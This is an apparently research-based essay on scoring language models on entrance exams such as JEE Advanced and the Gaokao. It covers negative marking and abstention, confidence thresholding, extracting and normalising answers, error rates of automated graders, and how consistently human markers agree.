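A sensible candidate who knows the marking rules should score at least as well as one who doesn't. Arora and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with the 296 single-correct and multi-correct items in JEEBench, worth 1,074 marks. They ran the items once with their usual prompt and once with a prompt that also gave the marks for right and wrong answers and let the model skip a question if unsure.

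GPT-4's total fell from 308 to 198. It earned fewer marks for right answers (404 instead of 489), as expected if it was skipping questions. But it also lost more marks for wrong ones (206 instead of 181), which excess caution can't explain. Arora and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 could not decide when to leave a question out. The longer prompt may also have made its answers worse, and comparing totals can't separate the two effects.

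Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested six models under several scoring rules, including an extreme one under which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Refusing is always best under that rule, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. When the researchers presented the same odds as a plain gamble, with no science question to solve, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. So the models could do the arithmetic but mostly failed to apply it while answering a question.

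When penalties were severe, models scored better with separate prompts for solving the question, estimating confidence and deciding whether to answer. With +1 for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, the average score on GPQA rose from −3.47 to −1.31, where a perfect paper scores 1 and a blank one scores 0. With +8 and −1, the same method lowered the average from 0.400 to 0.364, because the models refused questions worth attempting. The penalty for a single-correct item in JEE Advanced is between these extremes and makes a random guess break even, so I wouldn't expect the method to help much there.

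Those models date from 2024. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 models, most of them newer, with a penalty that makes a random guess worth zero on average. With four options, a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1/3, the same ratio as JEE's +3 and −1. Ranking the models by this score gave a similar order to ranking them by plain accuracy. GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while some weaker open models often did. Models generally abstained more on a hard set of graduate-level questions than on easier ones, so their abstentions partly reflected how likely they were to be wrong.

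The number of questions a model leaves blank is a poor measure of whether it follows the marking scheme. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of small open models to answer only if their probability of being right exceeded a stated threshold. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Moon cites earlier work in which four larger, frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but all four would have scored more at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 by abstaining every time.

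### Confidence thresholding

If a model can't be relied on to decide when to answer, the tester can make the decision for it. Confidence thresholding does this by sampling several answers and submitting an option only if a large enough share of them agree on it. Arora and colleagues used it on JEEBench in four steps:

1. Sample eight replies to each question.
2. For each option, compute the share of replies that chose it. If four replies give AB, no answer, B and AC, the shares are 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B, 1/4 for C and 0 for D.
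3. Try a range of thresholds on the papers from 2016 to 2021 and keep the ones that earn the most marks.
4. Apply those thresholds to the papers from 2022 and 2023, submitting the options that reach them. If none does, leave the question blank.

The best threshold for single-correct items was 0.125, or one reply in eight. Any option that appears in even one reply reaches this threshold, so the tester submits the most common answer and leaves a blank only if none of the eight replies gives one. This agrees with the arithmetic above. A random guess on these items loses no marks on average, so a model that does any better than guessing gains by answering everything.

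For multi-correct items, the best threshold was 0.75. Ordinary self-consistency in JEEBench included every option that appeared in at least half the replies, which can produce a combination that the model never gave. Suppose the model answers AB three times, BC three times and AC twice. A and C each appear five times and B six times, so the vote produces ABC. If the right answer is AB, that loses 2 marks. A threshold of 0.75 requires six replies out of eight, so only B is included and the model earns 1 mark.

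On the held-out papers, the gain was small:

| Method | Marks earned | Marks lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 109 | 43 | 66 |
| Self-consistency | 118 | 49 | 69 |
| Self-consistency with thresholds | 111 | 39 | 72 |

Thresholding lost 7 marks but prevented the loss of 10, for a net gain of 3. One multi-correct item going from −2 to +1, as in the example, makes the same difference, so the gain could easily be luck.

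In 2025, Mukherjee and Ghosh applied the method to that year's two JEE Advanced papers, together worth 360 marks, with ten replies per question. The thresholds differed by model, and GPT-5's was 0.35 for single-correct items.

| Model | Marks without thresholding | Marks with thresholding | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 291 | 295 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 254 | 285 | 31 |
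| Llama 4 Scout | 101 | 122 | 21 |
| InternVL3 8B | −22 | 13 | 35 |
| Random choice | −46 | −7 | 39 |

Mukherjee and Ghosh report the gains as percentages, with 157% for InternVL3 8B, and conclude that weak models benefit dramatically, but a percentage of a negative total means very little. InternVL3 8B gained slightly fewer marks than random choice did. Both were losing marks by answering, so answering fewer questions brought them closer to zero, the score for a blank paper.

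Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 31 marks with thresholding, moving from one mark behind GPT-5-mini to 26 marks ahead. Its accuracy on the 2025 questions was higher than GPT-5-mini's (77% against 71%), so it was probably losing marks on inconsistent answers that the threshold removed. But the full method also includes voting, which accounted for half of GPT-4's improvement, so some of Gemini's gain may be due to voting. Mukherjee and Ghosh also don't mention using separate exam papers to choose the thresholds. If they used the 2025 papers, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

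A confidence threshold chosen on one set of questions may not suit another. Moon calibrated the confidence of small models on one collection of trivia questions, then used the calibrated confidence to decide which questions to answer in another. With a required confidence of 0.75, this did worse than inviting the models to abstain. Past papers from the same exam are probably best for choosing a threshold, as long as the mix of questions has not changed much.

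### When the mix of types changes

The mix of question types in JEE Advanced has changed a great deal. In Mukherjee and Ghosh's set, which counts the English and Hindi versions separately, multi-correct questions fell from 96 entries (44%) in 2019 to 42 (22%) in 2025, with a low of 12% in 2023. Numerical questions, with integer or decimal answers, rose from 33% in 2019 to 49% in 2020 and were at 44% in 2025.

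We can see how much this matters by imagining a model of fixed ability that gets GPT-4's JEEBench score for each question type on every paper: 0.618 on single-correct items (including matching), 0.410 on multi-correct and 0.256 on numerical. The numerical score is the average of GPT-4's integer and decimal scores, weighted by the number of items.

| Year | Single-correct and matching | Multi-correct | Numerical | Expected score |
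|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 48 | 96 | 72 | 0.405 |
| 2020 | 36 | 72 | 104 | 0.370 |
| 2023 | 84 | 24 | 92 | 0.427 |
| 2025 | 64 | 42 | 84 | 0.412 |

The scores for 2019 and 2025 are nearly equal, because the 2025 paper has fewer multi-correct items but more of both the easiest and the hardest types for this model. Between 2020 and 2023, however, the score rises by 0.057, more than GPT-4 gained from self-consistency, even though the model's ability does not change.

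## Putting the question to the model and reading off its answer

To score an answer, the tester must first know what it is. This is usually easy with human candidates, who shade a box or type into a field. A model writes free text, and the tester has to find the answer in it. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *xFinder*, gave a small model, Llama 3 8B, a set of school arithmetic problems and read its answers using the rules from three widely used evaluation programs. The model scored 80.3%, 77.0% or 2.2%, depending on the program.

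### From prompt to mark

Five steps turn a question into a mark:

1. The prompt states what kind of answer the question needs (one letter, several letters, a whole number, a decimal) and where to put it.
2. The model generates a reply, up to a maximum length that the tester sets.
3. Answer extraction finds the final answer in the reply.
4. Normalisation puts that answer and the key into a standard form, so that "(b)", "B." and "Option B" all become B.
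5. The tester compares the two and awards the marks.

A failure at any step usually appears in the results as a wrong answer, so it is easy to blame the model for it.

Arora and colleagues told each model what type of answer to give, then found the answers in the replies by hand. A person can interpret almost any phrasing but has a lot to read, since eight samples for each of JEEBench's 515 questions make 4,120 replies per model. A reader who knows the key may also be tempted to find it in an ambiguous reply, so it is better to hide the key until the reader has recorded the model's answer.

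Zhang and colleagues used pattern matching for the objective questions in GAOKAO-Bench. The tester writes a pattern, such as "the answer is" followed by a capital letter, and software returns the text that fits it. This costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time, but it only works if the model uses the expected wording, so the prompt matters a lot. In tests by Yu and colleagues, one program extracted 75% of mathematical answers correctly when prompts told models to end with "The answer is" and their answer. It extracted 21% correctly from a second collection of replies, whose prompts lacked that instruction.

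A stricter prompt asks for only the answer. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi and colleagues, 2026) used such prompts with Japan's national assessment of ninth-grade pupils, asking for exactly one label with no explanation on multiple-choice items and a one-line answer on the others. This makes the answer trivial to extract, but a model that does not reason before replying cannot write out its working. Step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-4's JEEBench score, and a label-only prompt removes that gain. Models that reason separately from their reply lose much less, so the prompt could widen the gap between the two kinds of model.

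In Takami and colleagues' trial runs, GPT-5 sometimes returned a blank or overlong answer, so they added an instruction for GPT-5 alone that banned both. The fix was reasonable, but it meant GPT-5 took the test under different instructions from the other models.

Some programs look at the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token after the question, and record the letter with the highest. This always produces an answer, even when the model was about to write something else. Suppose the model gives "Let" a probability of 0.90, B 0.04 and C 0.02. The program records B, although the model would probably have begun its working with "Let" and might have ended at C. The method also needs access to the probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

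The last option is to have a second model read the reply. This can be an extractor, which returns the answer it finds for software to compare with the key, or an equivalence checker, which sees the key and decides whether the reply agrees with it. Both can handle wording that nobody anticipated. But *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) shows that extractors sometimes solve the question themselves instead of reporting the answer in the reply, which could give a weak model credit for the extractor's knowledge. Checkers can be too lenient. In examples from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), OpenAI's o3 accepted a set of solutions that was only partly correct.

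Molfese and colleagues conclude that traditional ways of reading multiple-choice answers tend to underestimate models' performance, and that models used to extract the answers also make systematic errors.

### One reply, four marks

Take an invented single-correct item. A stone falls from rest for 3 seconds, with *g* = 10 m/s². How far does it fall: (A) 30 m, (B) 45 m, (C) 60 m or (D) 90 m? The key is B, and a model replies:

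> The speed after 3 s is 10 × 3 = 30, so at first it looks as if the answer is A. But 30 m/s is the speed, and we need the distance. That is ½ × 10 × 3² = 45 m, which is option B. Leaving out the ½ would give D.

Under JEE's marking scheme, this reply can earn three different marks:

| Extraction rule | Answer found | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| First letter after "the answer is" | A | −1 |
| Last option letter in the reply | D | −1 |
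| Contents of the final box | None | 0 |
| A person reads the whole reply | B | +3 |

Taking the last letter works when a model corrects itself, but fails when the model goes on to discuss an option it has rejected. Asking for a boxed answer on the last line, as Pyeon and colleagues did for the Korean exam, avoids both problems if the model complies. Extraction errors can also raise a model's score. If the key were D, taking the last letter would award three marks for an option that the model had mentioned only as a mistake.

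### Replies without a usable answer

Arora and colleagues recorded "None" if a reply was gibberish, concluded that no option was correct, or gave the wrong type of answer, such as a fraction where the question asked for a whole number. The argument is that a candidate can't enter such an answer in the exam either, so the nearest equivalent is a blank.

The rule can raise a model's score when wrong answers lose marks, because a model that makes an error, gets a value that matches none of the options and reports this can score 0 rather than −1. The rule also affects voting, because Arora and colleagues left "None" out of the count. If five of eight replies find no correct option, two give B and one gives C, the tester submits B, though only a quarter of the replies gave it. Recording the three kinds of failure separately would show readers how often each happened.

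Zhang and colleagues were stricter. Their prompts specified the output format, and they argued that following instructions matters as much as knowledge. Exams work like this to some extent, since a candidate who shades the wrong box loses the mark. Yu and colleagues object that a test of knowledge and reasoning shouldn't count an irrelevant reply as an error. Their objection is strongest when the reply contains the right answer in an unexpected form. It is weaker when the reply contains no answer, because dropping those questions from the total would raise the score of a model that avoided the hard ones.

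One result in GAOKAO-Bench suggests how much the format can lower a score. LLaMA-7B and Baichuan2-7B-Base both scored 0.0% on the physics questions, which can have more than one right option, but above 16% in every other subject. A model picking at random from the 15 possible combinations of options would have only about a 1% chance of getting all 64 physics questions wrong. I suspect the answers were in a form that the patterns could not match, and a score well below chance is a good reason to look at the replies.

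Formatting may also explain why Qwen3-32B scored 52% on closed mathematics questions but 89% on open ones in Kyriazi and colleagues' test using Greek school entrance exams. The researchers suggest that the model could explain its reasoning but struggled to turn the result into the required label. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the questions were different and a fairly lenient model marked the open answers. On the university exams, adding five solved examples to the prompt raised one small model's score on closed questions from 57% to 65%, perhaps because the examples showed it the format. But on questions that needed a word or short phrase, the same change lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 11.9% to 0.4%.

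Molfese and colleagues also found that some replies were refusals, contained conflicting answers or ran into the length limit. Length limits are a particular problem for models that reason at length. Arora and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens, which was reasonable for GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-5 used several times as many tokens on the Korean exam at a higher reasoning setting, so a limit that suits the low setting could cut off answers at the high one. The score would then fall, and the tester might conclude that extra reasoning hurts performance. Worse, a pattern may mistake an intermediate result in an unfinished reply for the final answer. Testers should count the truncated replies and, if there are more than a few, repeat the run with a higher limit for every model.

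When answers are in another language, labels cause more problems than numbers. The Japanese assessment labels some options with characters such as ア and イ, so Takami and colleagues' software converts labels to a common form before comparing them. The Greek capital alpha looks identical to a Latin A but has a different character code, so a program that compares characters will treat them as different answers.

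### Numbers, units and formulas

JEEBench's tolerance of 0.01 suits answers given to two decimal places, because it allows for a difference of one in the last digit. But 0.01 is about 6% of an answer of 0.16 and less than 0.001% of an answer of 1,200. A relative tolerance, such as 1% of the correct answer, adjusts to the size of the answer but allows no error when the correct answer is zero. If the official key gives a range, the tester should use that range instead.

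Software details can determine whether an answer near the edge of the tolerance is accepted. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01. Ordinary computer arithmetic makes 0.17 − 0.16 slightly more than 0.01, so a program may reject an answer that the rule allows. Rounding can instead let through an answer that the rule excludes. If the key is 2.36, an answer of 2.346 is outside the tolerance, but rounding it to 2.35 first brings it to the limit.

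Grading answers with units requires some understanding of the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", or 0.5π and 90° in geometry. A program that compares only the numbers will reject both pairs and accept "3 minutes" for "3 hours". The simplest solution is to state the unit in the prompt, provided that the exam paper does so too.

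*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes normalising a formula as repairing small errors in the notation, then writing it in a uniform way, simplifying the algebra and making the units consistent. Software can then match 1/√2 with √2/2, or (*x* + 1)² with *x*² + 2*x* + 1. The answer key needs the same care, because reading it into the software can change it, as the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns.

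Mathematical equality is sometimes the wrong test. If a question asks for the factors of *x*² − 1, the answer is (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1), but a program that checks only for equality will also accept the original expression, *x*² − 1. The tester has to decide for each item whether the mark depends on the form of the answer.

The number of characters a written answer shares with the official answer can be a poor guide to whether it is correct. Takami and colleagues scored written answers this way, and two of the researchers also marked them by hand. On ten science questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest overlap of all 11 models, 0.324 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the human markers gave it 70%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a slightly higher overlap, 0.349, but got only 30%. Ten questions are too few to rank the models, but they are enough to show the problem with scoring by overlap.

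### How often the software is wrong

Huang and colleagues tested three popular programs that compare mathematical answers using fixed rules. The answers the programs accepted were right more than 99% of the time, but the programs accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. On a general science set, one program accepted only 47%. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the software accepts 86% of those answers, the measured score is about 77%.

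These programs also missed more right answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers are harder to compare. These misses would make the stronger models' lead look smaller than it is.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based program had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were right, and a hand check of 200 of these found only one mistake. Among Chinese school problems, the share was over 50%. The most common cause of the program's errors was ordinary words in the answer or the key, followed by differences in formatting and in notation, such as writing a range as an interval or as an inequality.

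The 38.5% and Huang and colleagues' 14% of missed answers measure different things and are compatible. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. Software that misses 14% of right answers would reject about 11 of those 80, along with the 20 wrong ones, so about 36% of its rejections would be mistakes.

An extraction error does not always change the mark. The best pattern-matching program that Yu and colleagues tested extracted 74% of answers correctly but marked 89% correctly, because when a model's answer is wrong, the answer extracted in error is usually wrong too. A strong model gives few wrong answers, so almost every extraction error loses it a mark.

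Chen and colleagues tested several methods on replies that people had checked. Math-Verify is a program for comparing mathematical expressions, LM Eval Harness and OpenCompass are general evaluation programs, and xVerify is a family of models that Chen and colleagues trained to check answers.

| Method | Correct verdicts, multiple choice | Correct verdicts, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 53.8% | 86.7% |
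| LM Eval Harness | 68.2% | 28.3% |
| OpenCompass | 72.5% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| xVerify, smallest version | 97.9% | 94.6% |

Math-Verify does well on mathematics and badly on option letters, which it was not designed for. The test is probably harder than an ordinary exam run, because Chen and colleagues deliberately varied the wording and labels of some replies. It also favours xVerify, which was trained on similar data. In mathematics, the accuracy of xVerify's smallest version fell to 91.9% on question sets it was not trained on, below GPT-4o's 94.8%.

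*General-Reasoner* (2025) reports an even larger gap between rule-based and model-based checking. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, a program based on Math-Verify accepted 22.2% and a checking model accepted 78.7%. Some of the rejected answers may have been wrong, since Gemini's judgement was the only standard. The checking model's advantage was particularly clear in physics and engineering, where answers take more varied forms. Some multiple-choice answers also failed because the answering model had written out the text of an option instead of its letter.

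Exam answers are mostly letters and short numbers, so a well-designed prompt should keep error rates below the worst of these. To reduce the remaining errors, Huang and colleagues combine the two methods, checking every answer with rules first and then using a model to check only those the rules rejected. This recognised about three percentage points more of the right answers than rules alone, while over 98% of the accepted answers were still right. They also found that checking models that write out their reasoning could accept meaningless text, such as empty or garbled characters. Testers should therefore remove blank and broken replies before using a checking model.

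### Calculators, web search and other settings

Arora and colleagues gave GPT-4 a calculator for the four basic operations. They ruled out more powerful tools because a program that can integrate a function would do part of the candidate's work. The calculator lowered GPT-4's score from 0.303 to 0.274. The model sometimes called nonexistent functions or entered invalid inputs, and most of its calculation errors were in algebra, where the calculator couldn't help. Newer models use tools much more reliably, so this result shouldn't be applied to them.

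The calculator experiment needed the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 0.303 without the calculator, using step-by-step prompting. The March version had scored 0.350 with the same method. Changing the version affected the score more than adding the calculator did, and readers of a report that named only "GPT-4" could not have seen this.

Web search changes what the exam measures, because once the exam has been held, a model may find coaching companies' solutions online instead of working out the answer. A tester who wants to measure problem-solving should turn search off. If search is on, the report should say so and give the date of the run, because more solutions appear online over time. The report should list the date with the exact model version, temperature, reasoning setting, length limit, number of attempts and available tools.

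### Checking the marks by hand

A tester can estimate the errors in automatic marking by drawing two random samples, one from the answers marked wrong and one from those marked right. Someone who hasn't seen the software's marks then decides whether each sampled answer agrees with the key. Both samples are necessary because checking only the answers marked wrong could raise the score but never lower it.

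Let *m* be the share of answers that the software marked right. Let *u* be the share of the marked-wrong sample that was really right, and *v* the share of the marked-right sample that was really wrong. The corrected score is

*m* × (1 − *v*) + (1 − *m*) × *u*

Suppose the software marks 160 of 200 answers right, so *m* is 0.80. The tester reads all 40 answers marked wrong and finds that 6 were right, so *u* is 0.15. In a sample of 50 answers marked right, one was wrong, so *v* is 0.02. The corrected score is 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.814. The net change is small because the two kinds of error partly cancel out, so the tester should report both rates as well as the corrected score.

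Even if a sample of 50 contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. The tester should do the check separately for each model and, where there are enough answers, for each question type, because a rule that extracts one model's answers correctly may miss another's.

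## Having teachers mark worked solutions and essays

Comparing an answer with a key works only for objective questions. Two competent teachers can give different marks to the same open response, such as a proof or essay in the Gaokao, so a model's score depends partly on who marks it and how their disagreements are resolved.

### Method marks and answer marks

In mathematics and science, markers work from a rubric, a list of the points in an open response that earn marks. Answer marks reward the right result. Method marks reward a step that would lead to the result if carried through correctly, and the candidate keeps them even if the arithmetic goes wrong later. Take an invented six-mark question: find the area enclosed by the line *y* = 2*x* and the curve *y* = *x*². A rubric might give:

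- 1 mark for finding that the line and the curve meet at *x* = 0 and *x* = 2
- 2 marks for setting up the integral of 2*x* − *x*² between the two points the candidate found
- 2 marks for integrating this to get *x*² − *x*³/3
- 1 mark for the answer, 4/3, provided that the method is valid

| Solution | Final answer | Marks under the rubric | Marks if only the answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 4/3 | 6 | 6 |
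| Correct until the last line, then a slip in subtraction | 5/3 | 5 | 0 |
| Puts the second meeting point at *x* = 1, otherwise correct | 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| Finds the area under the curve, 8/3, and halves it "because the line cuts it in two" | 4/3 | 1 | 6 |

The reasoning in the last solution is wrong. The line runs above the curve between the two points, so it never enters the area underneath, and half of 8/3 just happens to be the right number.

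A rubric also has to allow for valid methods that its writers didn't expect. A candidate could get the area above from a shortcut formula, (2 − 0)³/6, without writing an integral. Exam boards look for such methods by marking a sample of answers before the real marking starts. According to *走进2026年高考评卷点* (2026), a report on the Xinhua news agency's website (新华网), mathematics markers in Tianjin found more than ten ways of solving the long questions during trial marking and wrote a scheme for each, with its own scoring points.

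Those methods all came from school leavers. A model may use a theorem from a university course, which is valid unless the question asks for a particular method, but a teacher who has only the students' methods to refer to may not know how to mark it. Trial marking should therefore include some of the models' answers. The markers also need to agree on how much a solution must prove. If one teacher accepts the shortcut formula and another wants it derived, the same answer could get six marks or one.

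### Right answers from wrong working

Arora and colleagues read GPT-4's step-by-step solutions to 100 randomly chosen JEEBench problems to see how often it reached a right answer by wrong reasoning. The answer was correct in 27 solutions, but the explanation was correct in only 20. So seven of the 27 right answers, or 26%, came with faulty reasoning (the paper prints 28%). With only 27 right answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 45%.

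GPT-4 would have received marks for all 27 in JEE Advanced, as would a student who reached the answers the same way. The seven matter to anyone using the score as evidence that the model can reason.

However, an answer-only score can also understate a model's ability, and marking the working might have raised GPT-4's score. Arora and colleagues recorded the first error in each of the 80 flawed solutions. In 34, GPT-4 failed to find the right concept, in 15 it turned the right concept into the wrong equations, and in one it misread the question. In the other 30, the first error was in the algebra or arithmetic, so the solution was sound up to that point and would probably have earned some method marks. If those 30 solutions got half marks, the 20 perfect ones full marks and the rest nothing, GPT-4 would have scored 35%, more than the 27% it got for its answers.

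### Two markers, and a third if they disagree

*分数如何“不差分毫”* (施, 杨 and colleagues, 2026), an article in China Education Daily, describes the marking of the 2026 Gaokao. Beijing used 1,714 markers. Its system splits up each candidate's open responses and sends the parts to markers at random, so no marker sees a whole paper. Two people mark every open response independently, and senior markers check samples every day.

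If the two marks are close enough, the candidate gets their average. If not, a third person marks the answer, and the candidate gets the average of the two closest marks. If even those are too far apart, a panel of experts decides. 新华网 reports that Guizhou province uses this procedure, and Yunnan has a similar one.

Suppose two markers are allowed to differ by up to two marks, and they give an answer 7 and 10. A third marker gives it 9. The closest two marks are 9 and 10, so the candidate gets their average, 9.5. Averaging all three would give 8.7.

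Some English boards have two people mark a sample of the longer answers. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics*, explain that one approach awards the higher of the two marks, unless they are too far apart, while another always awards the senior examiner's mark. Hong Kong uses double marking only where it expects markers' opinions to differ, which excludes the sciences and history, according to *公開考試的閱卷與評級講座 問答精華* (2024), a question-and-answer sheet from its exam authority, 考評局. A tester who reports only that "two teachers marked each answer" has not explained how the final mark was decided.

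England relies more on a method called seeding. Senior examiners choose some real answers, agree on a mark for each, and mix them in with the others. Examiners don't know which answers these are. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), guidance from England's exam regulator, says that boards may stop an examiner whose marks differ greatly from the agreed ones, and may recheck their earlier work. Seeding can catch two markers who agree with each other but are both too generous, which double marking can't.

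### How far teachers disagree about students' work

We can't conclude much from teachers disagreeing on a model's answers unless we know how well they agree on students' answers. Holmes, Morin and colleagues measured this for Ofqual in *Marking consistency studies*. They had up to eight examiners mark the same 100 scripts from each of 23 exam papers, which covered seven subjects and were from 2016 and 2017. They compared each examiner's total for a script with that of the principal examiner, who is in charge of marking that paper. The table gives the standard deviation of these differences as a percentage of the marks available. GCSEs are exams for sixteen-year-olds, and AS and A levels come in the two years after.

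| Subject | Standard deviation of differences, lowest to highest paper |
|---|---|
| GCSE mathematics | 1.8% to 2.0% |
| GCSE biology | 4.0% to 4.5% |
| A level economics | 7.6% to 9.6% |
| GCSE English language | 6.3% to 11.7% |
| GCSE English literature | 8.9% to 14.3% |
| AS history | 10.2% to 14.8% |
| AS English literature | 9.8% to 15.8% |

Across all the papers, team leaders differed from the principal examiner by an average of 6.6% of the marks in either direction, and ordinary examiners by 7.4%. If one teacher marks two models' history essays and puts them five points apart, that is weak evidence that one model is better. A five-point difference in mathematics would be hard to attribute to the marker.

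These figures may be a little high for real exams, because nobody's grade was at stake and the differences were about a third larger than in the boards' own monitoring data. But Holmes and colleagues left out examiners whose marking the principal examiner judged poor, and a tester who recruits a few local teachers may have no one to make that judgement.

Averaging several marks reduces random differences. If markers' errors are independent, the average of three marks has a standard deviation 58% as large as one marker's, so a standard deviation of 14.8% falls to about 8.5%. Averaging doesn't correct a shared tendency to be generous or harsh. On one of the history papers, the examiners as a group gave 11% more of the marks than the principal examiner did.

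Rhead and colleagues used 16.4 million marking records from 2017 to calculate how such differences affect grades. The chance of getting the "definitive" grade, the one that senior examiners' marks would produce, ranged from 96% for a mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. In every qualification, the chance of being within one grade of it was above 95%. An answer can have more than one defensible mark, so a grade that differs from the definitive one isn't always incorrect, although Schools Week described an earlier version of this finding that way in *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade*.

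Statistics on appeals are even easier to misread. Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?* reports that 38.8% of the 513,045 papers reviewed after England's summer 2025 exams had a marking error. The rate for all papers must be much lower, because people ask for a review when they suspect a mistake.

### Why markers disagree

In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues asked experienced examiners to discuss 120 answers that had received conflicting marks. They sorted the causes into two kinds of error and two kinds of uncertainty. A marker may break the rules, for example by skipping a page, or may lose concentration and misread a word. Even a careful marker may be unsure what the candidate meant, or find that the rubric doesn't settle how much an answer is worth. Most of the difficult biology answers left examiners unsure what the candidate meant, while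 most of the English ones raised the question of what counts as good writing.

The area question above can produce the first kind of uncertainty. Suppose a candidate integrates *x*² − 2*x*, gets −4/3, and then writes "area = 4/3". One marker may assume the candidate knows that an area is positive and that the subtraction was the wrong way round, while another may assume the candidate just dropped an inconvenient minus sign. Better training won't tell the markers which is true, but a line in the rubric can make them treat the answer the same way.

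Disagreement also grows with the number of marks a question carries. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, a study from Cambridge Assessment, looked at questions worth up to ten marks that had a list of creditable points. It found that markers agree on a question worth *n* marks about as often as they would agree on all of *n* separate one-mark decisions. If two markers agree on 95% of one-mark decisions, they should agree exactly on a six-mark question about 0.95⁶ = 74% of the time. If they agree on 90%, the figure is 53%. Rhead and colleagues found exact agreement between 46% and 75% in the international research on six-mark questions, so both rates are normal for human markers.

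### GAOKAO-Eval's 54 examiners

In 2024, Lei and colleagues had 54 experienced Gaokao examiners mark answers by several models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B, to the open-ended questions on that year's papers. The examiners did not know that the answers came from models. At least three examiners marked each answer, and the model received the average mark. If the marks were far apart, the answer was reassessed and the marks adjusted. The examiners had guidelines for answers in which a model misunderstood the question, repeated itself, or gave an explanation instead of a direct answer.

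This is more careful than most marking of models' work. Each answer is marked three times, which is more than the Gaokao normally requires, and not telling the teachers where the answers came from removes the most obvious reason for bias.

Lei and colleagues argue that models' answers mislead markers more than students' answers do, and give four examples. In one, the model deduced that something was perpendicular from an argument about parallels. In another, it reached the correct answer despite errors in the intermediate steps. A third answer contained a classical Chinese poem that has never existed. In the fourth, the model copied out the whole passage when the question asked for a brief summary.

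Each of these is hard to mark for a different reason. When a right answer follows wrong steps, a marker who looks at the answer first may read the working too generously. A marker who doesn't know the classical texts well enough might not suspect that the poem is invented. The copied passage contains every point that a good summary would include, so a marker ticking off points could give it full marks, even though the model did not choose what mattered, as the question asked.

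### A statistic that doesn't measure disagreement

To show that markers disagreed unusually often, Lei and colleagues calculated an "inconsistent score rate". For each subject and model, they define it as the share of scores that are more than one standard deviation from the mean:

(number of scores *s* with |*s* − *μ*| > *σ*) / (total number of scores)

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of all that model's scores in the subject. The paper reports inconsistency in over 32% of cases and presents this as a sign that models' answers are hard to mark. But in any normal distribution, 31.7% of values are more than one standard deviation from the mean, so normally distributed exam scores would produce about the same figure whether or not the markers agreed.

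The formula also pools scores from different questions. Suppose a model answers five questions and the markers agree perfectly, all giving the answers 2, 6, 6, 6 and 10. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.5, so the 2 and the 10 both count as inconsistent, and the rate is 40%. Now suppose that one marker gives every answer 4 and another gives every answer 8. They disagree on every answer, but the rate is zero because no score is more than one standard deviation from the mean.

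This could explain why the rate was higher in politics, where it reached 41.18% for some models, than in physics, where it was often below 20%. If a model gets full marks on 85% of questions and nothing on the rest, the rate is 15% because 15% of the scores are zeros. A subject with more partial marks can easily have a higher rate. The politics figure also equals 7/17, and the paper lists 17 politics questions, 12 of them multiple choice. This may be a coincidence, particularly as the percentages printed beside those counts don't match them. But if the rate included the multiple-choice questions, most of the scores did not depend on the examiners' judgement.

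The teachers probably disagreed more when marking politics than when marking physics, since English examiners disagree more about essays than about mathematics. The teachers may also have found the models' answers harder to mark than students' answers. The inconsistent score rate can't establish either claim, and Lei and colleagues calculated it only for models, not for students.

### What to measure instead

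To measure disagreement, you need more than one person to mark the same answer. The simplest statistic is the mean absolute difference between their marks. If two markers give three answers 7 and 8, 10 and 6, and 5 and 5, the differences are 1, 4 and 0. The average is 1.7 marks, or 14% of the marks on a twelve-mark question. The mean signed difference is also useful because it shows whether one marker tends to be more generous.

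The intraclass correlation compares the disagreement between markers with the real differences between answers. In its simplest form, it is

*V*(answers) / (*V*(answers) + *V*(markers))

where *V*(answers) is the variance of the answers' true marks and *V*(markers) is the variance of different markers' marks for the same answer. If these are 9 and 1, the correlation is 0.9, so 90% of the variation in marks comes from the answers.

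This correlation can mislead when a model is very good. If nearly all of its answers deserve close to full marks, *V*(answers) might fall to 1. The correlation then drops to 0.5, although the markers disagree no more than before. It is therefore best to report the mean absolute difference too, and to calculate both figures for students' answers to the same questions. GAOKAO-Eval collected at least three marks per question, so its separate marks would be enough to calculate both figures for the models.

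### Handwriting, length and style

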